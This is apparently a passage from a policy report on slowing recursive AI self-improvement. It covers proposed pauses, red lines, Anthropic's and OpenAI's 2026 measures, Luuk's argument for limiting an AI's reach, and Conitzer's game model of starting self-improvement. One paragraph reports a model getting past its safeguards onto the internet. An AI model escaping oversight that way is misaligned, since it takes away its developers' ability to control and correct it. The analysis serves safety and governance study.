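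To slow the process, Chan and colleagues propose that governments consider making further development depend on adequate safety measures, or limiting how much capabilities may rise in a given period. They also suggest having ways to pause particular research jobs in data centres, and using isolated networks for risky tests. Governments would have to prepare all this in advance, because an explosion could move faster than ordinary policymaking. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a government could use these powers to slow every company except its favourite.

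Researchers disagree about fixed limits. In a statement agreed in Beijing, scientists declared that "No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval". Field and colleagues defined such red lines as limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments, and found that their 25 interviewees were divided over them. A precise threshold, such as a test score, may have little to do with the danger, while a vague one is hard to enforce. One researcher pointed out that a limit set too early could block useful work, and one set too late would be useless. Almost all the interviewees favoured measures based on transparency.

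Twenty of the 25 interviewees named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, before most of the events that now dominate the debate. Seven interviewees worked at leading AI companies, four had done so before, nine were academics, and the other five came from other companies or non-profits. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics were more doubtful.

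Field and colleagues don't present the sample as representative. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25, ten of whom they found through personal contacts and recommendations. People who already worry about the subject may have been more willing to talk about it. The interviews are more useful for learning people's reasons than for estimating how common those reasons are.

### Pauses and waiting periods

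In June 2026, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began building their successors. By September, the heads of rival companies were calling for restraint, but Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* warned that their competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

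That month OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of most of its capable models after one of them had got past its safeguards and onto the internet. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, OpenAI said the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. The pause is good evidence that the company could still stop its own training in 2026, but weaker evidence about what happens when nobody notices a fault.

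On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted to improve the model's security and alignment first. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers had moved from capabilities work to safety and related work, and that more than a hundred other employees were following. Smaller research projects would continue, and Amodei said he would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress on security by January.

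Six weeks is a significant handicap at the present pace. If software efficiency doubles every four and a half months, as in Chan and colleagues' example, a rival's would rise by about 24 per cent in that time, although Anthropic's smaller projects should make up part of the difference.

Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait after it trains a model that advances the frontier of AI, during which it will not use that model in research meant to make later models more capable. The wait adds directly to generation time. The largest training runs now take three months or more, so two weeks would add at most about 15 per cent to a turn of the loop. If a turn otherwise took only two weeks, the wait would double it. Even if everything else took no time, the wait would still allow 26 turns a year, and capability would rise about 67-million-fold if it doubled with each turn.

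The rule delays research by less than 14 days, because it covers only the new model and older ones can continue the work. If the new model would have worked twice as fast as its predecessor, the predecessor does one week's worth of the new model's work during the two-week wait, so the net delay is one week. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that the waiting period could grow over time. It would have to become much longer to give people time to understand systems that improved as quickly as those in the table.

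Amodei also wants federal law to require companies to assess risks before each training run, before using a model internally and before selling it. Public agencies or licensed auditors would test the models, and a regulator could block the release of any model that was too dangerous. UA.News quotes him as saying, "The only way to ensure widespread compliance is to enshrine it in law".

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, made a different proposal on the same day. They want to limit how far a superintelligent system may exceed human intelligence, and to require developers to put safeguards in place before systems pass each threshold. They argue that even a system designed to follow instructions could become hard to control once people no longer understood its decisions. Unlike a waiting period, which depends only on time, these limits could be enforced only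 if someone measured the gap between human and machine intelligence, and there is no agreed scale for intelligence.

### Limiting what a system can reach

Luuk (2026) argues in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* that intelligence is the wrong thing to limit, because a system's effect on the world depends more on what it knows and what it has the power to do. For example, a mediocre program that runs a power station can do more damage than a brilliant one that can only answer questions. He uses "control" to mean the machine's power to act, not people's ability to correct or stop it.

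His argument also concerns speed. Intelligence helps a researcher choose promising ideas, but a clever researcher and a dull one have to wait equally long for the same experiment. In Luuk's simulations, an agent looks for improvements among a mixture of useful and useless ideas. It picks the best idea with probability β and otherwise chooses at random. If a fraction f of the ideas is useful, its chance of picking a useful one is

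β + (1 − β)f

Suppose a tenth of the ideas are useful. An agent with β = 0.1 then picks a useful one 19 per cent of the time, and one with β = 0.9 picks a useful one 91 per cent of the time, so the better agent finds useful ideas 4.8 times as quickly. Its advantage grows as useful ideas become rarer, but never exceeds a factor of nine (0.9/0.1).

Luuk then made some steps wait for authorisation. In a digital setting with fast experiments, this cut the better agent's speed advantage from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. He concludes that such delays affect very intelligent systems disproportionately. For example, if one agent needs 10 days and another 90, the first is nine times as fast. If both also have to wait 30 days for permission, they take 40 days and 120, and the first is only three times as fast. But the better agent still finishes well before the other, and the delay protects people only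 if somebody refuses the dangerous requests.

The advantage has a ceiling because of how Luuk defines intelligence. His agents choose among ideas already available, so they can't do better than always picking the best one. A real system might invent an experiment that settles ten questions at once. Luuk presents the simulations as an illustration of his argument, not as a model of existing AI systems.

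He also accepts that his case is weakest where everything is digital, because experiments there can run at the speed of computers. Much AI research is digital, although a three-month training run is still a slow experiment. He proposes to "put physics in the loop", for example by requiring several people or a physical key to authorise a critical action. He also proposes keeping dangerous knowledge from the system, but this is hard to do in AI research, since a system that designs its successor has to know how AI works.

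Luuk objects that limits on intelligence come too late in a fast takeoff, because nobody could reduce a running system's intelligence as quickly as it improved. He thinks limits on reach and knowledge would work as well in a slow takeoff. This doesn't answer OpenAI's proposal to require safeguards before a system passes a threshold. Luuk's own simulations also show less intelligent agents making slower progress in every setting. The two kinds of limit are compatible, and a limit on reach would help if somebody had misjudged a system's intelligence.

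### Conitzer's game

All these measures assume that somebody has decided to begin, or is about to. In October 2026 Conitzer joined a working group at a meeting of FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, to list the conditions under which starting recursive self-improvement would make sense. One person left because he couldn't imagine any reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions ranging from better computer security to preventing the AI from taking over most of the universe with space probes.

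Conitzer thinks they disagreed because they imagined different outcomes. Some pictured a stronger version of present AI, others a system that builds factories and robots, and others a system whose ideas people couldn't grasp at all. In the last case, asking people for approval might be like asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey.

Conitzer then sets these uncertainties aside and treats the decision as a game in which two players, which could be companies or countries, each choose whether to start self-improving AI. A player gets a benefit of 1 from starting and no benefit from the other player's start. Each start also causes an expected damage of d, which both players suffer equally. (Conitzer writes r for the damage, but this report uses r for the returns to research effort.) If both start, the damage may add up to 2d, or it may stay at d, for example because self-improving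 AI either always destroys humanity or never does, however many players start it.

The table gives one player's payoff. Conitzer calculates this payoff for all three levels of damage when damage adds up, but only for the highest level when it doesn't. The payoffs for the other two levels follow from his formula.

| Damage, d | Both start, damage adds up | Both start, damage doesn't add up | Only this player starts | Only the other starts | Neither starts |
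|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| 3/4 | −1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | −3/4 | 0 |
| 3/2 | −2 | −1/2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 |

When d is 1/4, each player does better by starting, and both are better off than if neither had started.

When d is 3/4 and the damage from each player's start is added together, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Starting gives a player −1/2 rather than −3/4 if the other starts, and 1/4 rather than 0 if the other holds back. Each player therefore starts, whatever it expects the other to do, and both get −1/2, when each would have got 0 if both had held back.

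When d is 3/2 and the damage is additive, a player always loses more than it gains by starting, so neither player has a reason to start.

When d is 3/2 and a second start adds no further damage, a player's best choice depends on what the other does. If the other starts, the damage happens anyway, but starting too reduces the player's loss from 3/2 to 1/2. If the other holds back, the player does better by also holding back. This is a Stag Hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate.

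If a second start adds no damage, no value of d produces a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both players lose by starting together only if d is above 1, and then neither wants to start alone. Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between his two cases. If a second start adds half as much damage as the first, a d of 3/4 still gives a Prisoner's Dilemma, but a d of 3/2 gives a Stag Hunt. So two people who agree that self-improvement is dangerous may be in different games because they disagree about how dangerous it is.

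The two games call for different policies. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a promise from the other side to hold back changes nothing, because starting is better even if the promise is sincere. A penalty of more than 1/4 for starting would solve the problem. In the Stag Hunt, holding back is the better choice for a player who thinks the other is more than two thirds likely to hold back as well. Reports and inspections could provide that confidence without punishment, which supports the interviewees who preferred transparency to red lines.

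Amodei's call for legislation fits the Prisoner's Dilemma, as does OpenAI's request for common standards so that careful companies don't lose to faster ones. But Anthropic and OpenAI also each paused alone. They may have expected to lose little by pausing, or feared the damage from their own models enough to pause regardless of what their rivals did.

Conitzer finds the bad outcome of the Stag Hunt odd, because holding back seems the natural starting point. He imagines two neighbours sharing a house that may be extremely flammable. Both light candles because each expects the other to. They might have formed the habit when only tiny candles were sold and kept it after much larger ones replaced them. Similarly, AI companies may expect one another to go ahead with self-improvement because they have always gone ahead with weaker systems.

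In this game, a single number, d, combines the chance that people lose control, the harm that would follow, and every other danger. A company would lower d by improving its oversight or merely by becoming more optimistic, and both changes would have the same effect in the game.

Making AI safer can leave both players worse off. Suppose the damage adds up and better oversight halves d from 3/2 to 3/4. When d is 3/2, neither player starts and both get 0. When d is 3/4, both start and both get −1/2, because the improvement gives each player a reason to start but doesn't prevent a loss when both do. If oversight had reduced d to 1/4, both would have gained.

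The game also ends once the players have chosen, so nobody can start, see a warning and stop. Conitzer describes the single button as a convenient abstraction and notes that people could create a sharp decision by agreeing on a red line. In the pauses of 2026, companies made a series of smaller decisions. They trained a model, stopped, and planned to resume. Starting is less dangerous than it looks in the table for a company that can still stop. But a company that wrongly believes it will be able to stop later will underestimate d and may start when it should have held back.
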